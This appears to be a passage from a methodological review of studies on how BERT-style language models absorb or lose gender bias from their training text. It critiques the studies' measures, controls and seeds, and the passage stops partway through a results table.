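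A smaller test came closer to measuring ordinary stereotypes. The researchers turned sexist statements from a public dataset into 26 templates, 13 about women and 13 about men, such as "Women are good in ____" and "Men expect ____". Here they examined neutral and positive words as well as negative ones. Both forum models' completions described women as emotional. Only MoreSexistBERT's completions described them as good at manipulation, as expecting money, and as not good at science and engineering, combat or sports. Its completions described men as superior, stronger and much more violent than women.

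These answers look like transfer of sexist beliefs and are harder to explain as swearing alone. But there are very few templates, and they came from sexist posts, so they probably resembled MoreSexistBERT's training text more than LessSexistBERT's. That resemblance alone could have made MoreSexistBERT's completions more specific.

### Why counting words can mislead

A model contributes more words when it is less confident. Gross and colleagues note that BERT is usually less confident than the three other models, and so produces more variety. The effect can be large. In Caselli and colleagues' results for "Women are ____", HateBERT's top two words, both insults to women's intelligence, had probabilities of 0.188 and 0.128. Together they pass the 30% limit, so the count would include only these two. BERT's top three words had probabilities of 0.075, 0.032 and 0.027. No later word can exceed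 0.027, so BERT needs at least ten words to reach 30%.

This makes BERT's totals hard to compare with the others. It may also affect the comparison between the two forum models, since MoreSexistBERT produced 81 one-sided negative words and LessSexistBERT only 55. Greater variety could explain part of the rise from 13 to 29 toxic words for women, but it doesn't readily explain the fall from 10 to 6 for men.

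The counts can also mislead because they leave out words that a model gives to both genders. HateBERT's three most likely completions of "Women are ____" were all insults about intelligence, with a combined probability of 0.39. Yet its count for stupidity includes two words exclusive to men and only one exclusive to women. HateBERT probably also completed at least one template about men with "stupid", which removed the word from the count no matter how much more often the model used it for women. For the same reason, the higher counts for men in both forum models do not show that the models associate stupidity more with men than with women.

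A measure based on probabilities would avoid both problems. Let *N* be a fixed list of negative words with no gender in their meaning, and *T* a set of templates that each have a female version *f* and a male version *m*. The average extra probability of a negative word after a female subject is

$$D=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{w\in N}\big[P(w\mid t_f)-P(w\mid t_m)\big]$$

If "stupid" has a probability of 0.19 after "women are" and 0.10 after "men are", it adds 0.09 to the sum for that template, whereas the original count leaves it out. The difference in *D* between MoreSexistBERT and LessSexistBERT would then measure how much more hostile to women MoreSexistBERT's predictions are. Researchers can calculate it from the released models without new training.

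### Other differences between the two forum models

Sorting comments by sexism probably also sorted them by subject. A classifier is unlikely to label a comment sexist if the comment never mentions women, so the more sexist half probably contains many more sentences about women. LessSexistBERT would then have had less training in completing "women are ____" in the style of the forums, and its answers could be milder because its text rarely discusses women, not because it describes them more kindly. The main test can't separate these explanations because it counts only negative words. If MoreSexistBERT also produced twice as many compliments for women, the amount of text about them would be the better explanation.

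The two halves may draw on the eleven forums in different proportions. One of the forums, IncelTears, exists mainly to mock incels, and another, KotakuInAction, grew out of a dispute over video games. If the less sexist half contains more comments from forums like these, the models' training text differs in community and subject as well as in sexism. Gross and colleagues do not report how many comments each forum supplied to each half. They matched the halves by number of comments and give no word counts, so the amount of text may also differ. A stricter design would pair comments from the same forum that are similar in length and both mention women, with only one of each pair rated as sexist.

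The models also differ in vocabulary, because the researchers added tokens specific to each corpus to BERT's own. The model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 110,303,292 parameters for MoreSexistBERT and 110,201,784 for LessSexistBERT. Each added token requires 769 parameters, a vector of 768 numbers and one output weight, so the first model gained 256 tokens and the second 124. This affects the results directly, because a model can fill a single blank only with a word that is one token in its vocabulary. If some of MoreSexistBERT's 132 extra tokens are insults for women, they could raise its toxicity count even if its other predictions about women had not changed. Repeating the count with only BERT's original tokens would remove this doubt.

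Both models also seem to have trained for too long. Their prediction error on held-out comments reached a minimum and then rose, which is a sign of overfitting, or memorising the training text. MoreSexistBERT's error rose sharply from the 96th pass onwards. The researchers used that model after 96 passes and LessSexistBERT after 100. A phrase memorised from one prolific poster could therefore be mistaken for the attitude of a whole community. Testing each model at its lowest held-out error would show whether the difference between them depends on memorisation.

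Each corpus has only one trained model, so chance could account for some of the differences in the smaller categories. The related experiment in *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024), which trained BERT on text with stereotyped and anti-stereotyped content, used four seeds. Repeated runs have since become more practical, at least for small models. Trhlik and colleagues (2026) argue that the BabyLM corpus can produce much the same biases as a close copy of BERT's original training text that is about thirty times the size of BabyLM.

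Sorting words into categories depends on judgement. Two women with training in linguistics annotated the words separately, then settled their disagreements in repeated meetings, so Gross and colleagues did not calculate how often the two had agreed independently. Some decisions could have gone differently, such as counting "unicorn", for an ideal woman who does not exist, as a denial of existence, or "avalanche" as violence or power. The toxicity result is too large to depend on a few such decisions, but a difference of one or two words in another category could easily disappear with different annotators.

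Gross and colleagues acknowledge possible overfitting, the models' unequal confidence, and the chance that a shift in domain and a shift in bias go together, since some words typical of the domain are themselves offensive. They also list as limitations the choice of templates, the 30% limit, the focus on negative words, the annotators' cultural background, and the risk that further training introduces unnoticed biases. They do not discuss the single training runs, the unequal number of added tokens, or the possibility that the classifier selected comments about women.

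Despite these gaps, comparing the two models gives better evidence for transfer than comparing either one with BERT. Both corpora come from the same set of forums and the same period, which rules out many of the other factors that could explain the results for films or hospital notes. The evidence is strongest for hostile language about women and much weaker for stereotypes about their abilities and character.

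### News articles by journalists and by ChatGPT

Corpora can also be matched by having different writers cover the same events. In *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT generated text on downstream tasks*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Anand (2023) trained one RoBERTa model on 25,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and another on articles that ChatGPT wrote about the same events. For each article, ChatGPT received a human-written summary and an instruction to write about the same number of words as the original. Anand trained both models from scratch for 75 passes with the same settings.

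Anand wanted to find out whether machine-written text would harm future models by making them less capable or more biased. The question has become more practical since then, because developers now train some masked models, including Doctolib's French medical model, partly on such text.

To measure gender bias, Anand fine-tuned both models to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A program then made a male and a female version of each review by changing names, pronouns and other gendered words. A model's bias is its average sentiment score for the male versions minus its average for the female ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. Anand split the reviews in half five times, and each time fine-tuned on one half and tested on the other, then swapped them, which gave ten results per model.

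| | Trained on journalists' articles | Trained on ChatGPT's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the corpus | 8,966,581 | 8,798,474 |
| Different words | 159,105 | 90,145 |
| Names of people, places and the like, per article | 40.9 | 22.4 |
| Accuracy on film reviews | 0.851 | 0.858 |
| Sentiment gap, male minus female | 0.0056 | 0.0053 |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring its direction | 0.0117 | 0.0114 |

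The two models had almost the same gender gap. Both rated the male versions very slightly higher in all ten results, and each model had the larger gap five times. Anand found no significant difference (p = 0.147) and concluded that no evidence showed greater gender bias in the model trained on ChatGPT's text.

The p-value comes from a test that divides the difference in the first of the ten results, *d₁*, by a measure of how much the differences vary within each of the five splits, *sⱼ²*:

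$$t=\frac{d_1}{\sqrt{\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}s_j^2}}=\frac{0.0018}{0.00105}\approx1.7$$

By the same formula, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.001 to 0.0045. The average difference over all ten results is 0.0004, but the upper end of the interval is nearly as large as the gap of 0.0056. The test could therefore have missed a difference that is considerable relative to the size of the bias, though very small in absolute terms.

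The more serious limitation is that Anand did not measure whether the two corpora differ in their gender associations. ChatGPT wrote its text from summaries of the same articles, so a story about a male politician and his female lawyer presumably kept their genders and roles. If the stereotypes in both corpora are equally strong, two models that learned them fully would get the same score.

Fang, Che and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on the difference between such texts in *Bias of AI-Generated Content*. They had seven language models write news articles from *New York Times* and Reuters headlines, then calculated the share of male and female words among all gendered words in each article. ChatGPT's versions differed from the originals by 15.4 percentage points on average, the smallest difference of the seven models. When the original contained female words, ChatGPT's version had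 a smaller share of them in 57% of cases.

Differences in single articles can largely cancel across a corpus, and 57% is not far from an even split. ChatGPT also had only headlines in that study, so its articles probably differed more from the originals than those it wrote from Anand's summaries. The share of female words is also a weak measure of what a text associates with women. *A Feminist Analysis of Gender Bias* (2025), a master's thesis that did examine content, found some gender bias in both human and machine-written articles about the 2022 football World Cup. The machine-written ones explained more often how such inequalities could harm people. This result gives no reason to expect that Anand's two corpora had very different stereotypes, though it covers only one sports event.

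The measure may also have hidden a real difference. Anand tested the models only after fine-tuning them on the same film reviews, which could have given both the same small preference for male versions. A model might also link women with nursing and men with engineering and still score a review as equally favourable when its pronouns are changed. Testing the models' fill-in-the-blank predictions before fine-tuning would measure more directly what they had learned from the news. Anand pretrained one model per corpus and repeated only the fine-tuning, so the ten results don't show how much the gap would vary between models pretrained on the same articles.

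The two models probably also differ in vocabulary. Their vocabulary files, published under Anand's account name, isarth, are 838 kB for *roberta-news-chatgpt* and 829 kB for *roberta-news-cnn_dailymail*. If the gender gaps had differed, the vocabulary could have been the cause. Since the gaps are nearly equal, the difference in vocabulary matters only if its effect cancelled an effect of the text.

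Anand lists other limitations: the corpora were small (about 10 million tokens), the news came from a single source, sentiment was the only measure of gender bias, and ChatGPT has safeguards that other text generators may lack.

The study does show that a large change in style can leave the gender gap in sentiment almost unchanged. ChatGPT's articles used far fewer different words, had longer sentences and were harder to read than the journalists' articles, and the model trained on them classified reviews better in all ten comparisons, yet its gender gap was almost the same. This counts against the idea that any change of training text shifts every measure of bias. But it is weak evidence on whether RoBERTa takes on gender stereotypes from news, because nobody knows whether the two sets of articles differed in their stereotypes. Training a third model on the journalists' articles with the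 genders swapped would show whether the sentiment gap can detect such a difference.

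## Training text whose gender skew the experimenters set

Training text that experimenters write or alter themselves has a known gender skew, unlike Anand's news articles. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), Schröder, Schulz and colleagues wrote every training sentence and randomly chose how often each occupation would appear with a male pronoun.

### A random pronoun share for each occupation

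The experiment used 258 gender-neutral occupations and 30 templates such as "____ is a [occupation]" and "the [occupation] enjoyed ____ lunch". The researchers set the probability of a male pronoun for each occupation, such as 60% for "nurse", and a program randomly chose the correct pronoun for each blank using that probability. They held back 30% of the resulting 7,770 sentences and trained BERT on the rest for five passes. The program hid only the pronouns, so every prediction during training was about gender.

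Each occupation's probability of having a male pronoun was drawn from a bell curve. The curve's mean, between 0.25 and 0.75, set how common male pronouns were overall, and its standard deviation, between 0.10 and 0.35, set how much the occupations differed. Schröder and colleagues trained five models for each of 66 combinations of mean and standard deviation, 330 in all. The five models had the same occupation probabilities, but each was trained on newly drawn sentences.

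To test a model, the experimenters put each occupation into 20 new templates and averaged the probability the model gave to a male pronoun. They compared these averages with the occupations' actual shares of male pronouns in the training text, and kept the model for the rest of the study only if R² was above 0.7 (a correlation above about 0.84).

That figure is the minimum a model had to reach to be included, not an average, and the results section doesn't report how many of the 330 models fell short. Those with the smallest planted differences between jobs probably fell short most often. Chance cannot explain the models that passed, because R² across 258 occupations would average about 0.004 if a model's probabilities were unrelated to the text.

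The random assignment makes this strong evidence of transfer. The planted shares had no systematic relation to real employment, BERT's earlier associations or how common each job word is, so none of these can explain the match. A general drift towards "he" would raise the model's preference for "he" equally across all jobs and leave R² unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that a masked language model can learn the gender skew of individual occupations from text and apply it in sentences it has not seen.

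R² doesn't show how much of the planted skew the models took on, because it ignores the size of the differences. The conditions also made learning unusually easy. Each occupation had about 21 training sentences, so over five passes the model predicted a pronoun about 105 times per occupation. Ordinary masking, which picks 15% of word pieces, would have chosen a pronoun only about 16 times. Natural text also links pronouns to occupations less directly. A hospital note may mention a surgeon without any pronoun, or with a "she" that refers to the patient. The test sentences were new but, like the training sentences, were short statements about occupations. Whether BERT learns a skew as readily when it is spread thinly through millions of ordinary sentences remains open.

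Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022) revised the theory in a later version of the paper but reported the same experiment with the same numbers, so that version is not a second confirmation.

### Which vector measures recovered the skew

The study was mainly meant to test bias measures on models whose bias was known. Schröder and colleagues compared four measures based on the cosine between vectors. WEAT is the word-level test from which SEAT developed, and SAME is a measure they proposed themselves. The last column shows how much the spread of the scores differed among models with the same planted probabilities, so lower values are better.

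| Measure | How it scores an occupation | Average R² with the training text | Difference between matching models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun probabilities | Probability of a male pronoun in the blank | Above 0.7 (required) | 0.096 |
| SAME | Closeness to male words minus closeness to female words, adjusted for how far apart the two groups lie | About 0.4 | 0.121 |
| WEAT | The same difference without the adjustment | About 0.4 | 0.150 |
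| Direct Bias | Closeness to a gender direction found by principal component analysis | About 0.1 | 0.306 |
| MAC | Average distance from male and female words together | About 0 | Not given |

MAC's failure is unsurprising because it never contrasts male words with female ones. Direct Bias does, but it finds its gender direction by principal component analysis, which can pick the wrong one. That direction was on average 11 degrees away from the average difference between male and female words in models where Direct Bias did about as well as SAME, and 18 degrees away in models where it did much worse. The study of ClinicalBERT and depression also used principal component analysis to find its gender direction, which is another reason for caution about those small values.

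Even WEAT and SAME did well on some models and badly on others, although all the models in this comparison had demonstrably taken on the skew in their training text. Schröder and colleagues suggest that some models may store the association in a form that affects their predictions but that cosines cannot detect. A low score on a vector test is therefore weak evidence that a model has not taken on the skew.

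A test that compares two fixed groups of words can also miss a skew that doesn't follow the grouping. For WEAT's overall effect size, the researchers grouped occupations by how stereotypically male or female people consider them. But they had set each occupation's share of male pronouns at random, so on average the two groups had the same share. The effect size could reflect the planted skew only where chance had made the groups differ. The same problem could arise with a domain corpus whose stereotypes differ from those the test's designers had in mind.

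The general preference for one gender across all the jobs was also hard to recover. Only a version of SAME that averages the signed scores correlated significantly with it, though weakly (0.21).

### Gender-swapped text over 25 seeds

In the MultiBERTs experiment, Sellam and colleagues continued training each of their 25 copies of BERT for 50,000 steps on natural text in which a program had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. They also trained 25 new copies from scratch on the same text. The swaps weaken the link between pronouns and occupations but don't reverse it.

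The experimenters measured bias with Winogender, whose sentences cover 60 occupations. They froze each copy of BERT and trained five small classifiers on its vectors to decide whom a pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they calculated how differently the classifier treated male and female pronouns. The bias score is the correlation between these differences and US figures on each occupation's gender makeup. A score of zero means the differences do not track those figures.

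| | Accuracy | Bias correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original copies | 0.626 | 0.423 |
| The same copies after 50,000 steps on swapped text | 0.623 | 0.261 |
| New copies trained from scratch on swapped text | 0.622 | 0.192 |

Further training reduced the correlation by 0.162, more than a third, while accuracy barely changed. The correlation varied more than this between seeds, from 0.1 to 0.7 in the original copies and from 0.0 to 0.4 in the retrained ones. A researcher with only one seed of each could easily have compared an original at 0.2 with an unrelated retrained copy at 0.3 and concluded that swapping increased bias.

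Sellam and colleagues avoided this by comparing each copy with itself. If *r_s* is the bias correlation of seed *s* before the extra training and *r′_s* the correlation after it, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\delta=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{s=1}^{25}(r'_s-r_s)$$

To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 1,000 random samples of both seeds and occupations, allowing repeats, and recalculated the effect each time. The p-value, which is the share of samples in which the effect has the wrong sign, was 0.001.

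The same method shows why a study needs many test words as well as many seeds. Training from scratch on swapped text gave a slightly lower correlation than the extra 50,000 steps. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005 for this difference, resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132, which is not significant. A researcher who repeated the training 25 times but treated the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest would have been far too confident that the difference was real.

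The researchers did not train the original copies for 50,000 extra steps on unswapped text as a control, so the fall of 0.162 includes any effect of further training in general. That effect is probably small, since the copies had already trained for two million steps and their accuracy stayed the same. The models trained from scratch had as many steps as the originals, but the researchers hid at most 20 word pieces per passage for them and 80 for the originals, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of swapping either.

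The correlation of 0.192 that remained after training from scratch cannot come from an earlier BERT, because these copies started from random weights. The swapping changed pronouns, so words such as "actress" and "businessman" could still carry gender associations. The classifier may also have learned gender associations from its own unswapped training text. With only 60 occupations, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so the true value could be close to zero.

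### Female pronouns at the end of pretraining

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) controlled the training more tightly in *Pythia*. Pythia is a family of left-to-right models, not masked ones. Because they had saved each model's state throughout training and the exact order of the text, they were able to go back to a point near the end and repeat the rest with every male pronoun changed to a female one.

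The experimenters made this change to the last 7% of the training text (21 billion tokens) for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also changed the last 21% (63 billion tokens). The original and altered runs had the same starting weights, the same documents in the same order and the same number of steps, so extra training, subject matter and corpus size cannot explain a difference between them.

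On WinoBias, a test similar to Winogender, the models chose between two pronouns for an occupation. They chose the stereotyped pronoun less often in every altered run, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. General language ability fell only slightly. Biderman and colleagues show the size of these effects only in charts. They suggest that larger models respond more because they learn the patterns in their text more thoroughly.

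The two lengths of intervention are hard to compare because the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, falls during training. By Pythia's schedule, it had dropped to about a ninth of its peak when the shorter intervention began, but only to about a fifth when the longer one did. The longer run therefore had larger steps at the start as well as three times as much altered text. The shorter intervention still had a visible effect, which is notable given how little the weights were moving.

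The altered text has far more female pronouns than the original, and it also uses them for mechanics and nurses alike. A model that answered "her" to every WinoBias question would agree with the stereotype for typically female jobs and contradict it for typically male ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, that model would score 50%, the same as an unbiased one. The fall in most models' scores could therefore reflect a general preference for female pronouns.

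The largest model's result is harder to explain by a constant answer, which would not take it below 50%. Copying the new text faithfully would not produce this result either, since that text linked all jobs with women rather than reversing the stereotype. One possible reason is that typically male jobs had the most pronouns to change, so the model's associations for them changed most.

Biderman and colleagues ran each length of intervention only once per model. Starting from the same weights removes most of the variation between seeds, but the tests are noisy. *Pythia* leaves open whether the jumps in CrowS-Pairs scores during training reflect real changes in bias. *PolyPythias*, which covers additional training runs of the smaller models, attributes the large variance in its gender measures mainly to unreliable benchmarks.

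### Interventions of 2025 and 2026

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated the pronoun experiment using a design that removed the ambiguity about "her". They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, another left-to-right family. They first found the occupations for which a model resolved WinoBias sentences correctly when the pronoun fit the stereotype and wrongly when it did not. Then they changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned those occupations.

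The experimenters made the pronouns female for typically male jobs in one run, and male for typically female jobs in another. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences shrank in both runs and at both model sizes, more so in the smaller model. A general shift towards "she" could explain the first result but not the second. The interventions were short, at 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger.

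The comparison model repeated the same steps on the original text. This comparison was needed partly because the researchers had picked sentences on which the model was biased at one moment, and some of that bias would have disappeared in any new run. Also, two runs with identical starting weights and text gave different results. The researchers attribute this to splitting the work among many processors, and they trained three models for each condition to allow for it.

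The design still can't show that the model identifies who does the job, because the program changed every stereotypical pronoun in a matching document, whether or not it referred to the person with that job. The effect shows only that the model responds to pronouns and occupations that appear in the same document.

The closest recent work on small masked models is the BabyLM study by Trhlik and colleagues. They used a duplicated-text control to show that gender-swapped sentences reduce bias by more than extra text does. They compared models over the same 140,000 training steps, even when the corpus was larger. They also repeated the gender-swapped run with four seeds, and the bias and performance curves stayed similar. The charts show repeats only for the swapped corpus, so it is unknown how much the results for the original and duplicated-text models vary between seeds.

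Another of their interventions altered more of the text. A program cut the corpus into short chunks and used a language model to change the gender or race of someone mentioned in each. It changed gender in 79% of chunks, making the person non-binary in 28%, a woman in 27% and a man in 24%. The model trained on this text was less biased than the one trained on gender-swapped text, and its general performance was slightly better than the original model's. But the program also changed race in 6% of chunks and may have tidied some badly formed sentences, so the gender changes are not the only possible cause of these differences.

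In a further test, Llama 3.3 rewrote the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. This reduced bias only slightly, although deleting the same kind of sentence had clearly reduced it. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced Llama's own biases. Another possible explanation is that the polite versions still expressed the original stereotypes.

None of these results includes a separate figure for gender. The BabyLM corpus also has twice as many male terms as female ones (2.07% of words against 1.03%), and adding gender-swapped sentences evens out both this imbalance and the associations. But each training run takes only about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so a university group could train on text with a chosen gender skew and repeat the training many times.

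### Planted skews compared with natural ones

The experiments have different strengths as evidence about cause.

| | Masked model | Natural text | Comparison had equal training | Separates job associations from a general preference for one gender | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, jobs within one model | Yes | 5 per set of probabilities |
| Sellam and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with swapped pronouns | Not for the further training | Yes | 25 seeds |
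| Biderman and colleagues | No | Yes, with female pronouns | Yes | No | None |
| Nadkarni and colleagues | No | Yes, with changes near chosen jobs | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with swapped sentences added | Yes | No | 4, for the swapped text |

Among the experiments on masked models, the one by Schröder and colleagues shows cause most clearly but uses the least realistic text. Its finding probably extends to natural text, because in the MultiBERTs experiment, changing pronouns in ordinary books and articles weakened the same kind of association across many seeds. The experiments on left-to-right models have the best-matched comparisons and found a similar effect, but they are only indirect evidence about BERT, because left-to-right and masked models are trained to make different predictions.

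All these interventions were also large, changing pronouns throughout a corpus or in every document about an occupation, whereas hospital notes and general medical text might differ only slightly in how they describe men and women. *Rewriting History* warns that small edits may have no measurable effect, while replacing whole documents also changes word frequencies and subject matter.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), an observational study, shows why the size of the skew matters. It followed OLMo 3, a newer family of left-to-right models, through the training stages that turn a model into an assistant. When a profile did not state a person's gender, each successive stage made the model more likely to assume a woman. The text for the first stage had only a 7.7% surplus of female words. According to the paper, this is too small to explain the shift,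 but nobody has measured how large a shift such a surplus should cause.

A researcher could measure how much gender skew BERT absorbs at different doses by mixing sentences with randomly assigned pronoun shares into ordinary hospital notes, at a rate of one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and training BERT on each mixture with normal masking. The measure would be the slope of the model's pronoun probabilities against the planted shares. If the slope were close to zero at one in a thousand, a skew carried by similarly few sentences in real notes could hardly explain a large change in a model's bias score.

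## Text chosen to weaken stereotypes

If masked language models take on the gender associations of their training text, training them further on balanced or counter-stereotyped text should weaken the stereotypes they already have. Researchers have tried this with a feminist magazine, gender-swapped Wikipedia passages, and news sentences in matching male and female versions. Bias scores fell each time, but none of the three experiments included a second model trained on comparable ordinary text.

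The rule used earlier for gender-swapped text, in which a model moves a fraction *λ* of the way from its own association *b* to the corpus's *c*, plus a drift *n*, shows why a second model matters. Perfectly balanced text has *c* = 0, so the changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{balanced}}=-\lambda b+n,\qquad \Delta_{\text{ordinary}}=\lambda(c-b)+n$$

With the same invented values as before (*b* = 0.8, *c* = 0.4, *λ* = 0.5 and no drift), balanced text lowers the score by 0.4 and ordinary text lowers it by 0.2. Half of the fall with balanced text would therefore have happened without balancing. Balancing causes only the difference between the two models, *λc*.

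### A Dutch feminist magazine

In the Leiden University bachelor thesis *Mitigating gender bias in a Dutch language model*, Faber (2026) continued the pretraining of BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on 1,258,524 words of articles published between 2017 and 2025 in the feminist magazine LOVER. Faber tested the model on 500 occupations with gender-neutral Dutch titles, using the templates "____ is a [occupation]" and "The ____ is a [occupation]". Faber compared the Dutch words for "he" and "she" in the first template and those for "man" and "woman" in the second.

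The score for each sentence is the larger of the two probabilities divided by the smaller, so 1 means no preference.

| | "He" or "she", before | After | "Man" or "woman", before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 109.9 | 2.7 | 43.2 | 6.4 |
| Median score | 56.3 | 1.9 | 27.3 | 5.0 |
| Occupations leaning male | 491 | 317 | 493 | 493 |
| Occupations leaning female | 9 | 183 | 7 | 7 |

Faber concludes that training on the magazine greatly reduced BERTje's occupational bias. The adapted model recognised names and parts of speech about as well as the original, so Faber found no sign of general damage.

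The score has no prior correction, so a general rise in female pronouns would lower it for every occupation that leans male. There are clear signs of such a rise. The favoured pronoun switched from "he" to "she" for 174 occupations and from "she" to "he" for none. Eight of the nine occupations that already favoured "she" came to favour it more strongly. For "fashion model", "she" went from 10 to 35 times as likely as "he", which strengthens the stereotype.

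The magazine's pronouns could have caused this. It uses "hij" (he) 2,096 times and "ze" 9,162 times. "Ze" can mean "she" or "they", and Faber counts its probability as female. Articles that often mention groups of people could therefore have made the model more likely to predict "ze" without teaching it anything about women's work.

The occupations moved by very different amounts, so a uniform rise doesn't explain the whole change. The lead of "he" shrank by a factor of about 430 for "play-actor" but only about 4 for "taster". Differences between occupations probably shrank as well. Faber could separate the two effects by applying the prior correction.

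The results for "man" and "woman" suggest another explanation. If training made the model less sure of all its predictions, the effect would be like dividing each word's input to softmax, *z*, by a constant *T* above 1:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{man})}{P(\text{woman})}=\frac{z_{\text{man}}-z_{\text{woman}}}{T}$$

With *T* = 2, every ratio becomes its square root, so each occupation still leans toward the same gender. The median would fall from 27.3 to 5.2, close to the 5.0 that Faber found, and the split would stay at 493 to 7, as it did in Faber's results. A real weakening of gender associations could also produce these numbers. To tell the two explanations apart, Faber would need to know how well the adapted model fills blanks in general Dutch text, which the tests on names and parts of speech don't measure.

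Faber suggests that sentences of the "he" or "she" type are more natural and so more common in the magazine, which would explain why they changed more. That is plausible, but Faber used no control text, such as the same number of words from a general-interest magazine of those years, and reports only one adapted model.

### Writing by women and by men

Faber chose the magazine partly because earlier research had found fewer gender stereotypes in women's writing than in men's. In *Demographic-Aware Language Model Fine-tuning as a Bias Mitigation Technique*, Garimella, Amarnath and Mihalcea (2022) tested how such a difference affects BERT. They continued its pretraining on 50,000 texts by women and, separately, on 50,000 by men, first from blogs and then from Reddit. They repeated each run with five random samples and averaged the scores from two SEAT tests of career and family.

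| SEAT effect size, average | Blogs | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before further training | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| After training on women's texts | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| After training on men's texts | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Men's texts raised the bias score on both sites, while women's texts left it roughly unchanged. So further training doesn't always lower the score, and the writers' gender made a difference even when the source and number of texts were the same. Samples of only 10,000 texts gave smaller differences, as expected if the text caused them.

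This only partly supports Faber's choice of source. The model trained on women's writing scored lower than the one trained on men's, but hardly lower than the original BERT. The men may also have written more about work, and SEAT is an unreliable measure, so the difference may not reflect the men's attitudes to women.

### Gender-swapped Wikipedia passages

Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, used GAP, a collection of 4,454 Wikipedia passages in which a pronoun could refer to either of two names. They used a program to swap gendered words and first names, then trained BERT on the result for three passes. Unlike Faber, they used a prior-corrected score, following Kurita and colleagues.

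The test covered 60 occupations in three groups of 20, chosen using US employment figures for 2019. Women held at least 88% of the jobs in the female-typed group, at most 3.3% in the male-typed group and about half in the balanced group. Five sentence templates paired each occupation with 18 words for people, such as "my mother" and "my son".

The table shows how much naming an occupation raises or lowers the log-probability of female and male words. The last two columns give the log-probability bias score, which is the male figure minus the female figure.

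| Occupations | Female words, before → after | Male words, before → after | Bias score before | Bias score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed | −0.83 → 0.13 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Balanced | −0.35 → 0.20 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| Female-typed | 0.50 → 0.36 | −0.68 → −0.14 | −1.18 | −0.50 |

Before the extra training, naming a job from the balanced group, which women and men do equally often, made BERT less likely to predict female words. BERT had therefore learned more than employment figures.

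Afterwards, female words had positive scores for all three groups, but a general shift towards women can't explain the results by itself. Such a shift would lower every bias score, whereas the score for female-typed jobs rose from −1.18 to −0.50 because male words were no longer so unlikely with these jobs. The distance between male-typed and female-typed jobs also fell from 2.17 to 0.58, and a shift that affects all jobs equally can't change that distance.

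Training seems to have both weakened the occupational associations and shifted scores in general towards women. Multiplying every score by 0.27 and then moving it 0.19 towards women would put the male-typed and female-typed groups exactly where they ended up, and the balanced group at −0.08, near its actual −0.13. By this rough calculation, the associations lost almost three quarters of their strength, and a smaller general shift accounts for the rest of the change. Bartl and colleagues suggest that the swapped text may have contained slightly more female words, especially first names, which would fit that shift.

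It is less clear that swapping weakened the associations. Bartl and colleagues credit it because the scores moved as they had predicted, with unlikely pairings of gender and job becoming more likely. But GAP has equal numbers of male and female examples even before swapping, so training on the original passages might have weakened the associations too. They did not train a model on the original passages to check, and they used a single seed.

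### Why the method failed in German

Bartl and colleagues also tried their measure on a German BERT. German job titles usually have a masculine and a feminine form, and the feminine often ends in "-in". The model can use the ending to predict whether the hidden person is a man or a woman when the job title is visible, but not when it is hidden, so the score mostly measures grammar.

Female words scored between 2.05 and 2.14 in all three groups of occupations, and male words between 1.34 and 1.46. A measure of stereotypes should give different scores for mechanics and nurses, but this one gave nearly the same scores for both kinds of job. The researchers reported no German scores after training because any change would have had no clear meaning. Faber avoided the problem in Dutch by testing only occupations with gender-neutral titles.

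### News sentences in matched pairs

*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (November 2025) measured gender bias in seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT families. The researchers retrained only two sizes of BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. They left retraining RoBERTa and ALBERT for later because those models split the names of many test occupations into pieces.

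Their measure, MALoR, stands for mean absolute log of ratio. For *M* occupations and *N* sentence templates, it is

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{P(\text{he})_{ij}}{P(\text{she})_{ij}}\right|$$

The researchers averaged the log ratio for each of 60 occupations over 51 templates such as "____ dreams of being a good [occupation]". They took absolute values so that male-leaning and female-leaning occupations would not cancel each other out. A score of 0 means that neither pronoun is more likely for any occupation, and 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as likely as the other. The researchers also made versions of the measure for "his" and "her" and for common first names.

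Like Faber's score, MALoR has no prior correction, so a model that favours "he" equally for every job gets a high value. The score also depends heavily on which pronouns are used. The larger ALBERT scored 0.25 for "he" and "she" but 2.26 for "his" and "her".

The researchers trained on news sentences that contained one of the 60 occupations and a gendered pronoun or name. They added a gender-swapped copy of each sentence, which gave more than 6,000 sentences for each version of the test. They trained for 200 passes with five random seeds.

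| MALoR | BERT, smaller: before | After | BERT, larger: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" | 1.27 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.15 ± 0.07 |
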